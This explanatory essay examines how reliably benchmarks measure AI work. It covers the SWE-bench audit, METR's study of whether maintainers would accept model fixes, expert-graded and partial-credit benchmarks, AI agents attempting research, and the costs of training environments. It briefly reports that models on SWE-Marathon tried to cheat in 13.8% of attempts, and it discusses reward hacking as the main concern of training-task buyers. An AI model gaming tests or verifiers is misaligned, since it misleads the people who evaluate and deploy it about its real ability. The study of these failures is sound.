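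These additions make the marking fairer but do part of the programmer's job. With a limit of $2 per task, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public problems with the additions and 8.4% without them, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. Some of it may instead come from the models failing to work out what was wanted, which is part of what employers pay programmers to do. The benchmark can't separate the two causes, because its tests are unreliable without the requirements.

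The best score on the public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of these 731 problems were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five per problem, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation about five months after making it.

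Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that require unstated details and descriptions that omit or contradict what the tests require. OpenAI also found tests so lenient that incomplete repairs could pass. The engineers chose excessive leniency as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for only 4.1%.

A model can still pass some broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%. The top score is 80.3%, so at least 10 points of it came from tasks that OpenAI doesn't trust, and the model must have passed at least a third of those tasks. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memorization could explain others.

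Faulty tests can also distort comparisons between models. Heiner describes an office task in which the verifier accepts a phone number in only one format, which the prompt doesn't specify. Claude Haiku and the much stronger Claude Fable both score 20% on it. By his account, Fable gets the number right 80% of the time but varies the format.

OpenAI thinks the trouble comes from the source material. Programmers wrote these issues and tests for one another, often during long discussions, so an issue and its tests don't always make a self-contained task. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. That would probably help, but it gives up the cheap supply of tasks that made SWE-bench attractive.

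### Whether maintainers would accept the repairs

Even a sound test suite checks only whether code works. METR (2026) studied how many passing solutions the people who maintain the projects would accept. In the study, published in March, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and METR did not tell them which changes came from people.

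METR found that the models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks, but that the maintainers would have accepted a solution on only about 21%. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so their standards were strict or inconsistent. Dividing 21% by 0.68 to adjust for this gives about 31%. METR puts the adjusted gap between passing the tests and being accepted at 24 percentage points, and concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass.

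The size of the gap is uncertain because 47 repairs are a small sample. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points, still a large difference.

Some of the rejected solutions were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the fault, so the tests had missed functional errors as well as poor style. METR told the maintainers not to object to missing tests, which favored the models. But the models had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work.

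If developers had been training for the tests, we would expect the gap to widen over time. Scores from the tests did rise 9.6 points a year faster than scores from the maintainers, but this result depends on which models are included. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

In METR's study, maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected acceptable work. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because an unfair test often rejects a solution that was wrong anyway. METR's 27 issues also came from only three projects, and OpenAI had deliberately picked the problems that models found hardest, where unfair tests are most likely.

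### Experts, partial credit and very long tasks

In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional office work, experts write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers compare a model's finished work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Reviewers can reward a clear report or a sensible assumption that no test suite would detect, but human marking is expensive and hard to repeat. A model's win rate also depends on the professional who supplied the competing work, and it doesn't show whether either piece was good enough to use. Nor can reviewers see whether problems with the work would emerge later.

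Human marking gives some protection against direct training because it is slow. If a developer wanted 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and a reviewer needed half an hour for each attempt, the marking would take 32,000 hours. The developer would more likely train a model to imitate the reviewers, and that model would have the same weaknesses as AI judges and rubrics.

Other benchmarks keep automatic marking and need a rule for half-finished work. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well models operate a computer. When it was introduced in June 2026, the score was 20.6% counting only fully completed tasks, which is not comparable with scores that include partial credit. On 20-step jobs, a model with an independent 95% chance of getting each step right would average 95% if every step earned credit, and 36% if only complete jobs did. Partial credit reveals more about where models fail, but an employer may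 have little use for a form that is 95% complete. Partial credit also gives developers many small rewards to train on.

Very long tasks are scarce, and METR's suite has only five that take 16 hours or more. With five tasks, each is worth 20 percentage points. If a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, luck typically moves its score by 22 points. Adding tasks is expensive because testers have to establish how long the work takes people. At $250 an hour, paying three people to attempt one 16-hour task costs $12,000, not including the cost of writing the task and its verifier.

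*SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long software tasks, with attempts averaging 27.2 million tokens (fragments of text). Leading models solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. The designers had reviewers attack the test suites to find loopholes and added several layers of checks, but models still tried to cheat in 13.8% of attempts.

### Research marked by its original authors

Research has most of the features that make work hard to grade. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research without an answer key. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the character of tabular data. An AI agent worked on each question and wrote a paper. The researchers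 who had written the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and a separate computing budget. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete papers. They did all the engineering except for one bug in the harness, which people had to fix. People also extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

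The two agents began with ideas much like the authors' but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents could also get reviews from a subagent that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the authors made later. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

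Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Blind review is also an unreliable standard, since two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of them, but the low scores suggest that neither paper was near the borderline. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, they saw nearly all the same failures. These results are for mid-2026 models, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra might do better.

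This kind of evaluation needs unpublished work and several days of an expert's time. A reliable AI reviewer would make it much easier to run, but developers could then use the same reviewer for reinforcement learning. The subagent's harsh verdicts suggest that such a reviewer may be possible. But, as Kirgis and colleagues also point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed equally perceptive.

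### Who builds training environments, and what they cost

AI developers already buy large numbers of realistic tasks for training. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this market for Epoch AI's newsletter. Specialist startups build many of the environments, but older data companies such as Surge and Mercor also sell them and can quickly staff a large project. AI developers also have their own teams, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Software companies sometimes help because they know their own products best.

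| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Supply contract, per quarter | often six or seven figures |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the ordinary price |

These are mostly individual recollections, and the interviewees expected the market to change quickly. The website price comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of such copies to train an agent. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

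The computing for each task can cost more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed that a model writes 500,000 tokens in each attempt, at $15 per million, and makes 64 attempts:

0.5 × $15 × 64 = $480

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the computing costs $2,400 in total. Mechanize concluded that buying a $100 task would be a false economy and predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each. Mechanize sells such tasks, so this is partly a sales argument. The estimate also uses the price customers pay for computing, which is usually more than the developer's own cost. But the conclusion holds at half that price, since a faulty verifier wastes all the computing spent on the task.

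Buyers want nearly the same things from a training task as from a test. Barber and Denain's interviewees cared most about resistance to reward hacking. They also wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, and some would drop a task once the success rate reached about 70%. One interviewee thought the best people to build training tasks were probably the creators of widely used benchmarks. Suppliers sell the same environments for both purposes, although one startup employee estimated that they got 10 to 20 times as many requests for training as for benchmarks.

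A good private test is hard to keep private because it is expensive to build. Heiner estimates that 1,000 expert-written programming tasks of 60 hours each would cost $15 million, and that replacing a third of them would cost another $5 million every year. At $15,000 each, the tasks would cost far more than the usual price of a training task. An organisation that had spent this much would be tempted to recover some of it by selling the tasks to developers, who would then train on them. The figures are hypothetical and come from another seller, but they help explain why few organisations maintain large tests of realistic work.

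### Whether enough environments would cover most work

An optimist could accept these difficulties and still expect training environments to cover most valuable work. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that existing methods can reliably automate a kind of task if the pretraining data cover the necessary knowledge and a verifier can score the result. In their view, this requires money and specialised labour but no new science. They expected steady progress as people looked for problems worth the cost of automating, but thought that many automatable problems were still too expensive.

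On the opposing view, which resembles Burnham's "contingent" world, developers have to train models for each ability separately. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave this view limited support. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Demand was moving towards office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, which suggests that buyers did not expect training on mathematics and code to be enough for that work.

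These views are closer than they seem, because a developer might be able to afford to buy every gain separately. Suppose valuable work consists of 10,000 kinds of task, and each kind requires 100 training tasks that each use $2,400 of computing. The table shows how the total cost at two prices depends on how far the gains transfer.

| Price of one training task | Every kind needs its own tasks | One kind in five is enough |
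|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $3.4 billion | $0.7 billion |
| $15,000 | $17.4 billion | $3.5 billion |

By comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. The numbers of kinds of work and tasks are invented, and elaborate tasks would need more computing than this. Still, if weak transfer were the only obstacle, developers could train models to do most work. They would mainly have to leave out kinds of work that earn too little to justify their own environments, and they would have to keep paying as jobs and software changed.

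The calculation holds only if somebody can build a verifier for each kind of work, and this assumption is the weaker part of the optimist's case. Ten thousand environments like SWE-bench would cover the parts of jobs that tests can check. The other parts would improve only if gains on verifiable work transfer to work that programs can't score, and a larger budget doesn't guarantee that.

Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that this transfer was incomplete in mid-2026. The agents were good at the engineering, which resembles the coding tasks that developers train on heavily, but showed poor judgement about which experiments to run and when to start again. But judgement may simply be harder, and an experiment on two papers can't show whether it had improved since earlier models. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get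 stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. So engineering had advanced faster than informed people thought, and judgement may do the same if developers find a way to score it.
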